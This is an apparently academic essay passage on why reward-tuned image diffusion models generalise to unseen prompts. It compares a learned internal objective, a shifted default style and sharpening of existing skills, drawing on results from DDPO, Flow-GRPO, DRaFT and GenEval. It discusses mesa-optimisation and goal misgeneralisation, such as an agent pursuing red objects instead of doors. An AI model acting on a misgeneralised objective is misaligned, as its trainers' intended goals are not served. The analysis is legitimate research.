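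In the example of the drawing and the photograph, a noisy picture that the base model would finish as a drawing one time in ten has a value of 5.25. A slightly different one that it would finish as a drawing half the time has a value of 5.72. The ideal push leads from pictures like the first toward pictures like the second. This push can't simply be the gradient of the judge's score, because that score is meaningful only for finished pictures. Uehara and colleagues point out that the ideal push and the score's gradient coincide only at the very end of denoising.

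The result makes the claim about information precise. Subtracting the base model's movement from the ideal tuned model's leaves the direction in which the picture's prospects of a high reward improve. If a tuned model came close to the ideal on unseen prompts, comparing it with the base model would therefore give information about the reward on those prompts.

A network can follow the gradient of the value without computing the value anywhere, just as a ball rolls down a hillside without measuring its height. Suppose that every pixel of the base model's pictures varies independently along a bell curve, with the same spread for every prompt, and that the reward is average brightness. The value then rises linearly with the brightness of the noisy picture, so its gradient is the same everywhere. The ideal tuned model therefore satisfies the theorem exactly with a pure style shift, adding one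 fixed amount of brightening at each noise level, whatever the prompt or picture.

The theorem also doesn't cover transfer, because it describes the best push separately for each prompt. A network that gave the ideal push on every training prompt and no push on any other would fully meet the training objective.

Real methods don't compute the ideal push either. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO and many other methods all fit the network to the base model's output plus an estimate of this gradient. The exact gradient is impractical to compute for images, so the methods differ mainly in how they estimate it. DDPO and Flow-GRPO multiply the random noise drawn at a step by the score of the finished picture, so noise that preceded a high score becomes a direction to push in. Other methods differentiate the judge. In every case, the training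 program makes the estimates on training prompts, and the network learns to reproduce them. The program makes no estimates for held-out prompts, so what the network adds there depends on how it generalizes from training.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues identify a further gap between theory and practice. The usual KL penalty compares the two models' denoising paths from the same seed and leaves the distribution of seeds alone. The optimum under that penalty is

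$$p(x_1,x_0\mid c)=p_{\text{base}}(x_1,x_0\mid c)\,e^{\,(r(x_0,c)-V_1(x_1,c))/\beta},$$

where $V_1(x_1,c)$ is the value of the seed. Promising seeds can't become more frequent, so the formula takes back part of the reward for pictures that come from them. If the sampler added no noise at all, each seed would determine its picture, the two terms in the exponent would cancel, and the optimum would be the base model unchanged.

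Their remedy is to add enough noise during tuning that the finished picture no longer depends on the seed. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes this amount of noise as sufficient for reaching $p^*$. Uehara and colleagues instead tune the distribution of seeds along with the network. For the flow models described earlier, the required noise means setting $a$ in $\sigma_t$ to $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. That is about twice the Flow-GRPO setting and in the range that damaged its images, so the theory doesn't guarantee that those runs approach $p^*$. DDPO had no penalty at all. The formulas in this section describe a useful ideal, which an actual tuned model may not closely match.

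### Whether denoising is itself a search

An image generator takes dozens of steps, each improving on the last, and this might already count as a search through possible pictures. If so, the generator would meet half the definition of an optimiser before tuning began.

The ordinary sampler does very little of what a search usually involves. It holds one noisy picture at a time and never compares alternatives or goes back to an earlier one. The base model takes the same kind and number of steps, so the repetition can't distinguish a model that has learned the judge's preferences from one that hasn't. By contrast, a program that drew 24 pictures and kept the one with the judge's highest score would be searching by an objective.

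A defender of the view that the model has learned an objective has a good answer to part of this objection. Gradient descent, like the tuned sampler, holds one candidate at a time and never returns to an earlier one, yet Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers because they search for better parameters. According to the value-gradient result, ideal tuning adds a gradient step to each denoising step, so the defender can argue that the tuned sampler should count as an optimiser in the same way.

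A training program calculates its gradient afresh each time from an objective available to it. The tuned network could in principle do something similar by estimating the score within a single step. But it could also have learned during training which way to push in a given kind of situation. The sampler takes the same steps in both cases, so the number of steps doesn't show whether the network represents an objective.

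The definition may also be too narrow. Hubinger and colleagues themselves say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. A network might estimate the score of the likely result and use that estimate to adjust the velocity, without listing alternatives. It seems reasonable to count that as a learned objective, because the estimate exists and the output depends on it.

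### Turner's objection

The main objection to this view comes from an essay about reinforcement learning in general, Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that reward only determines which of a system's existing tendencies become stronger, and that people misread its role when they treat it as the trained system's goal. Rewarding a robot for putting rubbish in a bin strengthens its routines for finding and lifting rubbish. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was already having them and they helped.

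The argument fits image generators well. It covers the methods DDPO is based on, where the score scales the updates but the network never receives the score as input. If pictures with soft backgrounds score well, the update strengthens whatever produced those backgrounds. The argument needs some adjustment for tuning methods that differentiate the judge, because the judge's internal workings also shape the update, though only during training.

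Turner disputes the argument that training should produce models that aim at reward because it selects for models with high reward. He replies that training selects equally for everything that goes with high reward. If an agent receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that try to maximise it.

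When an aesthetic judge scores pictures of 45 animals, many features could go with a high score, such as warm light, a blurred background or a painterly finish. A model that had learned to produce only those features would do well in training and, quite possibly, on unseen prompts such as toasters. The same reasoning weakens the argument from unspecified means. The training program generates hundreds of pictures in each round, so it can produce a new way of scoring highly by chance and then make it more common, even if the finished network never searched for it.

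The objection denies that the model is a "reward optimizer", which Turner's essay defines as an agent that reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner notes that an agent could meet this test without any internal representation of reward. His definition is about behaviour, whereas the one in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is about structure. A generator could therefore have an internal objective, such as making pictures that match their prompts, and not be a reward optimizer in his sense, because it would give up the judge's approval to match the prompt.

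The best reply is that the objection defeats an argument for the view but doesn't show that the view is false. If training selects equally for reward and for whatever goes with it, it doesn't select against a representation of reward either. Olli Järviniemi makes this point in a review posted under Turner's essay. He agrees that trained systems don't maximise reward by definition, but thinks there is a real possibility that "optimizing a lot for getting high reward" will describe some of them well.

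The reply grows stronger as the training prompts become more varied. When the judge checks a different request each time, few simple features can stand in for the reward, and those that can must depend on the prompt. Turner allows that many different tasks may all strengthen reward-based processing, while each task-specific routine gets support only from its own task. But he argues that such training selects just as strongly for systems that simply do the rewarded tasks. An image generator of this kind would have become better at counting and placing objects, without needing to evaluate anything.

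Pretraining is a further complication, because the essay is mostly about agents that learn from scratch, and Turner says he hadn't analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model. An image generator has already learned a good deal about pictures before reward tuning begins. If that includes a visual quantity that happens to track the judge's score, tuning could strengthen its influence on the output without having to create it. The generator would need no concept of being trained or rewarded for this to happen.

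The objection is strongest for models tuned on a narrow set of subjects with a judge that never receives the prompt. The known gains in those models give almost no reason to think they learned an objective rather than a look. A learned objective is more plausible when training is broad and the judge checks images against the prompt, though an improved skill would explain the same gains.

### What the view predicts

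The view risks fitting any result. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that learned to reach doors in mazes where every door was red. In a new maze with blue doors, it might head for red objects that aren't doors. A generator could likewise acquire an objective that matches the judge's preferences for animals but not for kitchen appliances, so a low score on a new prompt wouldn't show that it had no objective. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. The view is testable only if its proponents specify the objective in advance.

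The simplest version of this view is that the model has learned a fair approximation to the judge's score. Some results count against a very general approximation. FUDOKI, tuned on short prompts about objects, improved on similar benchmarks but not at all on long descriptions. A defender can reply that the internal estimate is poor so far from the training prompts. This is reasonable, since Uehara and colleagues note that ordinary learned reward models are also reliable only near the data used to fit them. But the reply gives up part of the view's appeal, which was that an internal judge would work on any prompt.

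Even so, this version makes predictions that the other explanations don't share, including one about features that help on the training prompts and hurt elsewhere. Suppose warm light raises the score of every training animal but lowers the score of a steel toaster. A model that estimates the judge's score should use cooler light for the toaster, even though tuning always rewarded warm light. If tuning had instead shifted the model's default style, the toaster would be warmer. If it had concentrated the model on images it could already draw, the light would be cool only as far as the base model already leaned that way. Practice at counting or placing objects gives no reason to expect any particular light.

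If the model has learned an objective, it should also be able to recover from faults that never arose during tuning. An experimenter could test this by stopping the denoising halfway and substituting a noisy picture that is heading for a low score because of such a fault. A network that evaluates where the picture is heading should steer it toward a better result if one is still possible, whereas a network with a stock of learned corrections should do so only for faults that resemble the ones it learned to correct.

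The most distinctive prediction is that some quantity inside the network tracks the score the finished picture will receive, whether the prompt asks for giraffes or a toaster, and that the network depends on this quantity when it draws. Finding the quantity with a probe would support the claim that the network has information about the score. To support the claim that it uses this information to choose what to draw, an experimenter would have to change the quantity and see the pictures change to match. If reversing it made the model draw crooked toasters, miscounted giraffes and misspelled signs, each a failure by the standards of its own prompt, a learned objective would be by far the most natural explanation.

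## The view that the model's default style has shifted

A prompt such as "a toaster" leaves most of the picture unspecified, including the lighting, the background, and even whether it is a photograph or a drawing. A generator has to choose these details, and its usual choices are its default style. Reward tuning may simply change that default. If the new style scores well on almost any subject, pictures of toasters will score higher after tuning, just as pictures of wolves do, even though nothing in the model tracks the reward.

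This explanation requires fewer assumptions than a learned objective. A photographer who buys a better lens takes sharper pictures of everything, including subjects they didn't buy it for. But tuning would have to change the look in much the same way for every prompt, and the judge would have to score that look higher on every subject. The aesthetic predictor from the DDPO experiments is simple enough that we can work out what this would involve.

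### A fixed push on every picture

The predictor works on CLIP's embedding of a picture, the list of 768 features that CLIP extracts from it. A version of the predictor's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, has five layers, but with no nonlinear function between them they reduce to a single linear one. The score is therefore

$$s(e)=w\cdot e+b,$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $w$ is a list of 768 fixed weights and $b$ is a constant. Suppose tuning moves the embedding of every picture by the same vector $\delta$. Each picture then gains

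$$s(e+\delta)-s(e)=w\cdot\delta .$$

The original embedding has dropped out, so the gain doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

Black and colleagues generated 50 pictures for the prompt "wolf" before tuning and 50 after the judge had scored 20,000 training pictures. The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63, which would make $w\cdot\delta$ equal to 0.68. If the shift were uniform, toaster pictures that averaged 5.20 before tuning would average 5.88 afterward. The standard error of each wolf average was 0.03, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.2 for single pictures. The average tuned wolf therefore scored about three standard deviations above the average base wolf, so tuning did more than make the higher-scoring half of the base wolves more common.

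A developer who posts as RiversHaveWings (2021) had already found a direction of this kind in other data, by fitting a linear regression to CLIP embeddings of rated photographs. The direction could make a generator's output more attractive, and the posted examples included a witch and variants of *Starry Night*.

The equal gain is only an approximation, because the scorer rescales each embedding to length one before it applies the weights. The fixed push then turns the embedding:

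$$e'=\frac{e+\delta}{\|e+\delta\|}.$$

Adding $\delta$ turns an embedding less if it already points toward $\delta$. Suppose $\delta$ has length 0.3 and points the same way as $w$. A picture whose component along $w$ starts at 0 ends up at 0.29, while one that starts at 0.50 ends up at 0.68, a gain of only 0.18. So pictures that already have the favoured look gain less, even when the same $\delta$ is added to every picture.

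### Why toasters gain less

In the DDPO experiment, ordinary objects gained less than unseen animals, so the prediction of equal gains, taken strictly, is wrong. The rescaling could explain the difference only if the base model's images of ordinary objects were already closer to the favoured look than its images of animals.

Two defenses of the view are more plausible. CLIP's embedding measures style only indirectly, so the same style, such as thin black lines on white paper, may move the embedding of a furry wolf further than that of a smooth toaster. The network may also apply the new style fully to prompts like the ones it trained on and only partly to others.

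A default style matters only where the prompt leaves the style open, so if the default has shifted, the gain should be smaller on prompts that specify a style. The results of Ren and colleagues are consistent with this. In their tests, DDPO's aesthetic gain was much smaller on complex prompts from users than on plain animal prompts. But those prompts differ in much else besides style. Comparing "a toaster" with "a colour photograph of a toaster" would be more informative, because these prompts differ only in whether they specify a style.

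With so many allowances, the view fits almost any pattern of declining gains. A learned objective that worked less well far from the training prompts would produce the same pattern. The size of the gain therefore does little to distinguish the two explanations, and looking at the images is more useful.

### The look that each judge rewards

With the aesthetic reward, DDPO shifted the model from naturalistic pictures to artistic drawings, which Black and colleagues describe in an article about the work as minimalist black-and-white line drawings. The file-size rewards had equally general effects. The model removed backgrounds and smoothed whatever was left when rewarded for small files, and added fine noise and sharp edges when rewarded for large ones. An empty background shrinks the file whatever the subject, which would explain why this kind of gain carries over to unseen prompts.

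The line drawings are less clear evidence of what the aesthetic predictor rewards. According to a footnote in the same article, the scoring model was "not exactly… correct" because of a problem involving number formats and the CLIP encoder, so the drawings may reflect a faulty copy of the predictor. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It audits the predictor on three large collections, including 81,444 works from the art encyclopedia WikiArt. A later study of scoring models, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), reports that the audit found the predictor "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism".

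The two findings could both be right. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* points out that a pattern across a collection of images doesn't predict how the score will change when someone alters a single image. Photographs might score well on average even if producing line drawings was the easiest way for Stable Diffusion to raise its score further. The fault doesn't weaken the style-shift view itself, which requires only that the scorer in use rewarded some particular look.

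Preference models also favour certain looks, even though they take the prompt into account. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) studied them on inpainting, which means filling in a missing part of an image. HPSv2 favoured bright light, vivid colours and rich detail, while PickScore favoured dim light, muted colours and simple compositions. This may be why the HPSv2 gain carried over so well in Ren and colleagues' tests, since a generator can make a bright, detailed picture for almost any prompt.

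In *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026) varied the reward and compared how the resulting images looked. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 200 rounds with each reward, using their own method and no KL penalty. Most of the rewards included a vision-language model's answer to a yes-or-no question about the picture.

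| Reward | Look of the tuned model's pictures |
|---|---|
| PickScore | Somewhat muted, recognisably AI-generated |
| PickScore, plus "does it match the caption?" | Less so |
| "Does it match the caption?" alone | No consistent style, with obvious flaws |
| Caption match, plus "is it of professional quality?" | Often not photorealistic |
| Caption match, plus "does it look photorealistic?" | Mostly realistic lighting and a consistent look |

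PickScore's muted look is consistent with the inpainting results. When the reward measured only how well images matched their captions, no common style emerged, so a model can get better at matching prompts without converging on one style. Developers can also shift a model's style on purpose. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) used anime pictures as the reference for the reward, and the model's style shifted to anime.

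### Cartoons that the reward never mentioned

DDPO's other drift is harder to interpret. In the runs on animals and their activities, where LLaVA scored the pictures, nearly all of them became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward did not specify a cartoon style.

Black and colleagues offer two explanations. Animals doing human activities probably appear more often in cartoons than in photographs, so the model may have moved toward a style in which it could already draw such scenes. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognise the content of a simple cartoon more easily.

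These explanations have different consequences for unseen prompts. If LLaVA interprets cartoons more easily, a cartoon style should raise the score of almost anything, including a dog on a lawn, and the gain would carry over as expected under the style-shift view. If the cause lies in pretraining, a cartoon style should help with a duck taking an exam but not with the dog, which the base model can already draw well as a photograph. One could test whether LLaVA contributes to the effect by having it score a realistic and a cartoon version of the same correct scene.

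Combined with the pretraining explanation, the style-shift view can also account for pictures that match their prompts better. If Stable Diffusion draws ducks at exam desks more reliably as cartoons, a general move toward cartoons would improve that match. The judge would reward the improvement, even though the model had learned nothing new about ducks or exams.

Hu and colleagues saw much the same drift when they rewarded the model with CLIPScore instead of a LLaVA-based score. All of DDPO's sampled pictures of animals and activities took on a cartoon style, and the backgrounds tended toward a single colour on prompts about coloured fruit and pairs of objects. So the drift isn't specific to LLaVA, although CLIP might also recognise simple pictures more easily.

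Their own method, B²-DiffuRL, comes close to being a control for style. It compares pictures that branch off from the same half-finished image, so it gives little credit for style, especially early in training. The sampled pictures kept the base model's styles, and on the animal prompts the inception score, a rough measure of variety, fell only from 1.318 to 1.313, while DDPO's fell to 1.289. Yet B²-DiffuRL's gain on held-out prompts of this kind was no smaller than DDPO's. The cartoons were therefore not necessary for the gain, though they may have contributed to DDPO's.

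### A style can spread by accident

McAllister and colleagues also compared their method with Flow-GRPO, using the combined reward of PickScore and caption match. Flow-GRPO's pictures drifted in style on every prompt they tried. The researchers attribute this to noise in the updates. If they are right, the drift was mostly not a response to the reward.

Most of the random noise that Flow-GRPO reinforces had nothing to do with the picture's being good. A simplified calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose a noisy image consists of $D$ numbers, and the score depends on only one direction among them. If we standardise the scores, multiply each picture's noise by its score and average over $N$ pictures, then

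$$\text{useful part}\approx 1,\qquad \text{random part}\approx\sqrt{D/N}.$$

With $D=65{,}000$ and $N=24$, the random part is about 52 times as long as the useful part. Real training averages over many prompts and steps, which shrinks the random part considerably. But the reward doesn't correct what remains, because the random part is assumed to have no effect on the score. Since all prompts share the same weights, the remaining random part can change the pictures for every prompt.

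The drift in these runs does look aimless. After 670 rounds and again after 1,000, Flow-GRPO's model drew simple cartoons for most prompts. Its pictures had vertical stripes at round 600 and heavy horizontal stripes at round 830, but the horizontal stripes were gone by round 835. A look that comes and goes like this is unlikely to be what earned the score. McAllister and colleagues also compared the two methods at roughly equal reward and still saw more drift in Flow-GRPO's pictures.

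Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They judged the drift by eye, and they switched off the KL penalty and classifier-free guidance, so Flow-GRPO was less constrained in these runs than it often is. With guidance on, tuning had a much smaller visible effect and mainly added background detail. Their less noisy method also drifted when training continued far beyond 200 rounds. Its colours became steadily more saturated, and PickScore eventually began to fall.

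If they are right even in part, a new look that appears on every prompt is weak evidence for the style-shift view. That view requires the look to have caused the higher score, but the pictures would look just as uniform if the style had spread alongside some other improvement that caused it.

### Fixed changes that raise scores on many prompts

A more direct approach is to make one fixed change to the base model, use it for every prompt, and measure how much of the tuned model's gain it reproduces. The simplest change is to add a stock phrase to the prompt. *Best Prompts for Text-to-Image Models and How to Find Them* (2022) searched for the best set of keywords to add to Stable Diffusion prompts and found one that gave better results than the keywords most popular with users. So a fixed phrase can improve pictures across prompts without any internal estimate of a score.

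*Self-Rewarding Large Vision-Language Models for Optimizing Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used a similar idea as a control. Its system rewrites the user's prompt to get a better picture, and the rewritten prompts often contain words such as "fantasy" and "intricate". To check whether the gain came only from stock words, the researchers combined the most frequent ones at random into six tags and added these to the original prompts. The same control would suit reward tuning. Adding the tags to the base model's prompts would show how far they raise its scores toward those of the tuned model.

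Researchers can also train an addition to the prompt instead of writing it in words. *IPGO* (2025) uses the gradient of a reward to adjust the prompt's representation, and reports gains on unseen prompts. Because the method changes only this representation, the gains must come from what the generator could already do.

The closest published comparison with a reward-tuned model is in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026). A steering vector is a direction added to a network's internal activations, usually the same one for every input. The researchers fitted such vectors to reproduce the effect of reward tuning in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, then compared the steered model with the tuned one on 128 test prompts for each reward.

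| Change in test conditions | Share of PickScore gain recovered | Share of text-reader gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers of denoising steps and strengths of guidance | 90–96% | 85–101% |
| Larger pictures | 92–94% | 93–98% |

The vectors also reproduced the PickScore models' loss of colour and variety, which would be expected if PickScore tuning mostly makes a general change to how images look. The researchers trained each set of vectors with only one seed, so it is unclear how much the shares would vary from run to run.

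The text-reader result makes it doubtful that the tuned model has learned only a style. The requested lettering differs from prompt to prompt, so no single look could score well with the text reader across prompts. Yet steering vectors recovered most of the text-reader gain as well. If the vectors are the same for every prompt, a fixed change in the network's activations must be able to improve different pictures in different ways, perhaps by strengthening whatever part of the network copies letters from the prompt.

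*Where and How to Perturb* (2025) found both kinds of effect in a study of attention heads, the components that pass information between parts of the image and the prompt. Some heads imposed a style such as "psychedelic" even when the prompt was empty, while others enhanced a style only when the prompt specified it. Reward tuning would shift the default style if it strengthened the first kind of head, and would make the model follow style requests more closely if it strengthened the second.

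### Opposite requests

A default style should give way when the prompt asks for another style, but it may not if the shift is strong enough. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that tuned models drifted toward photorealism even on prompts that explicitly asked for a cartoon. The drift was hard to judge from one picture, so the researchers used a detector to compare each picture with the base model's picture for the same prompt, and penalised the tuned model if its picture was more photorealistic.

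*Position* (2025), which argues that aesthetic tuning narrows artistic expression, tested models on prompts for unconventional or deliberately unattractive pictures. Within each family of models, the one tuned on preferences generally followed such prompts worst. DanceFlux did especially badly. In about 64 percent of cases, its picture fitted the request for an unconventional look no better than one it made without that request. The base models did reasonably well, so the prompts weren't simply too hard. Flux Krea was an exception, since it was tuned on preferences and still did best in its family. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on GenEval did slightly better than its base model, which suggests that tuning on preference judges, rather than reward tuning in general, makes models keep their default look.

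A uniform shift can raise even a score that is meant to measure agreement with the prompt. CLIPScore is essentially the product $t_c\cdot e$ of the prompt's embedding and the picture's. If every picture's embedding moves by $\delta$, the gain on prompt $c$ is $t_c\cdot\delta$, and the average gain is $\bar t\cdot\delta$, where $\bar t$ is the average prompt embedding. The average gain can be positive because prompts have a good deal in common.

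But now take two opposite requests, "a bright kitchen" and "a dark kitchen". To measure how well the model distinguishes them, add the scores of the two pictures with their own prompts and subtract the scores they get when the prompts are swapped. The result is

$$M=(t_{\text{bright}}-t_{\text{dark}})\cdot(e_{\text{bright}}-e_{\text{dark}}).$$

Adding $\delta$ to both pictures leaves the difference between them unchanged, so $M$ stays the same. Both kitchens may look better and score higher, but the contrast between bright and dark hasn't improved. The same limit applies to layout, since a model that always places the first object on the left will satisfy "left of" prompts and fail "right of" prompts.

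## The view that the model repeats its own best images more often

If the base model already draws both a bright kitchen and a dark one correctly on some seeds, tuning can improve the contrast between them by making the model draw both correctly on more seeds. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) describes a gain that looks like this. Given the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", Stable Diffusion v1.4 drew a faithful picture less than half the time. After tuning on a mix of PickScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic predictor, it almost always did.

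Zhang and Liu call this kind of gain sharpening, meaning that for each prompt, more seeds lead to the kind of picture that only some of them gave before. The finished image $F_\theta(x_1,c)$ still depends on the seed $x_1$. Sharpening is easy to confuse with a literal cache, in which the network would store a few high-scoring pictures and return one of them whatever the seed, so the image would hardly depend on $x_1$.

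### Collapse onto a few pictures

A model tuned for too long can come close to repeating its best images. Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, computes the gradient of the reward and passes it back through some or all of the denoising steps. They used it to tune Stable Diffusion on the 45 animal names from DDPO, with the aesthetic predictor's score as the reward. The pictures improved at first, but eventually the model produced very similar high-scoring images.

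They tried two remedies. One was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the judge during training, but the pictures collapsed even at a dropout rate of 95 percent. The other was an extra reward for differences between the pictures in a batch. This made the batch more varied but lowered the aesthetic scores, and some pictures became overly stylised.

The collapse in DRaFT isn't a clean example of a model repeating its own best images. DDPO and Flow-GRPO can reward only images the model has generated, whereas DRaFT uses a gradient that shows how to change an image to raise its score, so it can lead to images the base model would practically never produce. The aesthetic predictor also never receives the prompt, so even a model that only returned stored images could score higher on held-out prompts. It couldn't do this with a judge that checks each image against its prompt.

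Reinforcement learning also reduces variety. The survey of GRPO methods by Liu and colleagues treats this as a general problem, and describes one method, DisCo, that penalises similar faces within a single picture of several people. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain the loss with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how fitter types take over a population. Suppose the pictures for a prompt fall into several kinds, such as different layouts, and kind $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the pictures and an average score $\bar r_k$. Then

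$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\bar r_j\Big).$$

Kinds that score above the average become more common and the others become rarer, until only the best is left. The solution has the form

$$w_k(t)\propto w_k(0)\,e^{\bar r_k t},$$

which is the same exponential weighting as in the optimum under a KL penalty, with training time $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. In the earlier example of the drawing and the photograph, the drawing's share would rise from 0.1 to 0.94 by $t=5$, though its score is only one point higher.

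Reweighting can make a rare kind of picture the most common, but a kind that starts with a share of zero stays at zero. The equation also treats each prompt separately, so it can't by itself explain a gain on held-out prompts.

When Liu and colleagues prompted a Flow-GRPO model with "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", it produced nearly the same expression and camera angle each time. They had switched off the KL penalty in these runs, so a penalised model might keep more variety. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with PickScore to score the images. One of their measures of variety uses DreamSim, a model designed to match human judgements of how similar two pictures look.

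| Model | Diversity (DreamSim) | PickScore, rescaled to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 | 0.173 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.376 | 0.735 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.741 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.859 |
| DRIFT, their own method | 0.469 | 0.913 |

The penalty restored little of the lost variety. One likely reason, given in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, is that the penalty acts only on pictures the tuned model still draws. Once a kind of picture has disappeared from its samples, nothing in training pushes the model to bring it back. Another, from *DiverseGRPO*, is that the penalty is weakest in the early steps, because it is divided by the size of the noise, even though the first third of the steps accounts for about two thirds of the variety.

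DiverseGRPO and DRIFT both reward variety directly, and both produced more varied images and higher scores than ordinary GRPO. At least part of the collapse is therefore a side effect that isn't needed for higher scores. However, DRIFT recovered only about a third of the lost diversity, on a measure it also used in training.

### What one tuned picture is worth in base pictures

These measurements show that pictures become more alike after tuning, but not whether the base model could already produce the pictures that remain. Zhang and Liu studied this question with the public Flow-GRPO adapter for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which was tuned with rewards from GenEval's detector. They used GenEval's 553 official prompts, none of which is among the adapter's 33,199 distinct training prompts. For each prompt, they generated 32 pictures with the base model and 32 with the tuned one, using the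 same seeds for both and a sampler that added no further noise.

Zhang and Liu counted a picture as correct only if it met every requirement in the prompt and contained exactly the requested number of each object. GenEval's official rule is more lenient and usually accepts extra objects. On the same pictures, the base model scores 0.64 and the tuned model 0.94 under the official rule, close to the published 0.63 and 0.95. Under the strict rule, they score 0.51 and 0.91. Zhang and Liu preferred the strict rule because a picture meets it exactly when that picture gets the highest possible reward.

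Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ pictures for a prompt is correct. If $m$ of $n$ pictures are correct, an unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ pictures that contain no correct one. Suppose 5 of the 32 pictures are correct and $k$ is 8. There are 10,518,300 ways to choose 8 pictures from 32, and 2,220,075 of them include only failures, so

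$$\text{pass@}8=1-\frac{2{,}220{,}075}{10{,}518{,}300}\approx 0.79 .$$

The base model produces a correct picture for this prompt only 16 percent of the time. In eight attempts it usually produces at least one, but someone has to be able to pick it out.

To compare the two models, Zhang and Liu define $k^*$ as the smallest $k$ at which the base model's pass@k reaches the tuned model's pass@1. If $k^*$ is 8, the tuned model succeeds with one picture about as often as the base model does with eight. They call a skill sharpened if $k^*$ is at most 32 and tuning raises pass@32 by no more than 0.02. The limit on pass@32 is meant to exclude skills where tuning made many new prompts solvable.

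### Skills the base model already had

Four of GenEval's six skills met this definition.

| Skill | Base pass@1 | Base pass@32 | Tuned pass@1 | Tuned pass@32 | $k^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Two objects | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Colours | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5 |

The base model could solve nearly all these prompts within 32 attempts, and tuning brought its first attempt close to that level. Attribute binding, which means giving each of two objects its own colour, fits the view less well. Its $k^*$ is 8, but tuning also raised its pass@32 from 0.90 to 0.98. Spatial relations don't fit the view at all, since even 128 attempts by the base model were less likely to produce a correct picture than one attempt by the tuned model.

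The flat pass@32 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the base model had already solved all but six of the 353 prompts for these four skills. Zhang and Liu acknowledge this, and say that the figures measure what was lost in exchange for the gain and do not set a limit on what tuning can achieve.

The six remaining prompts are more informative. After tuning, the model solved three of them on most seeds, including "a carrot and a couch" on 31 of 32. It never solved the other three, which asked for a purple bear, a brown orange and a white kite. Zhang and Liu also generated 128 pictures for each of the six prompts with the base model. It produced three to seven correct pictures for each prompt that tuning fixed, and none for the other three. This is what sharpening predicts, though six prompts is a very small sample.

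Across all the skills except spatial relations, the tuned model did best where the base model had already done well.

| Correct base pictures out of 32 | Number of prompts | Tuned model's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0.31 |
| 1–2 | 15 | 0.44 |
| 3–8 | 56 | 0.82 |
| 9–16 | 91 | 0.93 |
| 17–32 | 275 | 0.97 |

Sharpening would produce this pattern, because the model learns from a group only if its pictures differ in score. When each picture has a 2 percent chance of being correct, about 62 percent of groups of 24 contain no correct pictures, compared with fewer than 2 percent of groups when the chance is 16 percent. But some prompts may be harder for any model, which would produce a similar pattern.

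If tuning only sharpened the model, drawing several pictures from the base model and keeping one that the judge accepts should give much the same gain. Zhang and Liu estimated how much of the gain this would recover. For each prompt, they used the base model's pass@k, capped at the tuned model's success rate. In the earlier example, the base model succeeds 16 percent of the time and its pass@8 is 0.79. If the tuned model succeeded 90 percent of the time, choosing among eight base pictures would recover about 85 percent of the gain.

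| Base pictures to choose from | Share of the gain recovered, all skills except spatial relations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 46% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 90% |
| 16 | 95% |
| 32 | 97% |

For these skills, then, tuning mostly saves the work of generating and checking extra pictures. But the comparison assumes the detector is right. If it accepts a bad picture, the error counts as a success for both selection and tuning.

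### Why the gain reaches new prompts

A cache that stored a good picture for each training prompt would have nothing to return for a new prompt, so it can't explain any of the gains on the 553 test prompts. The single-object prompts are the clearest case, because the training set contained none and the tuned model's success on them still rose from 0.84 to 0.98.

The two scoring rules differ only in how they treat extra objects. Under the official rule, the base model already scored 0.98 on single objects, so most of its failures under the other rule were pictures with extras, such as a second bench beside the first. Tuning on other kinds of prompt made the model less likely to add extras, and this carried over to single-object prompts.

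Zhang and Liu also tested the same adapter on 256 prompts about 20 object classes, including 132 from its training set. The tuned model's success rates were 0.92 on trained prompts and 0.97 on untrained ones for two objects, 0.97 and 0.92 for counting, and 0.95 on both for colours. A model that worked as a cache of its best images should have done much better on the trained prompts.

Success on new counting prompts rose from 0.55 to 0.94, even though counting offered the best conditions for memorising. It made up 29 percent of the training samples but had only 160 distinct prompts.

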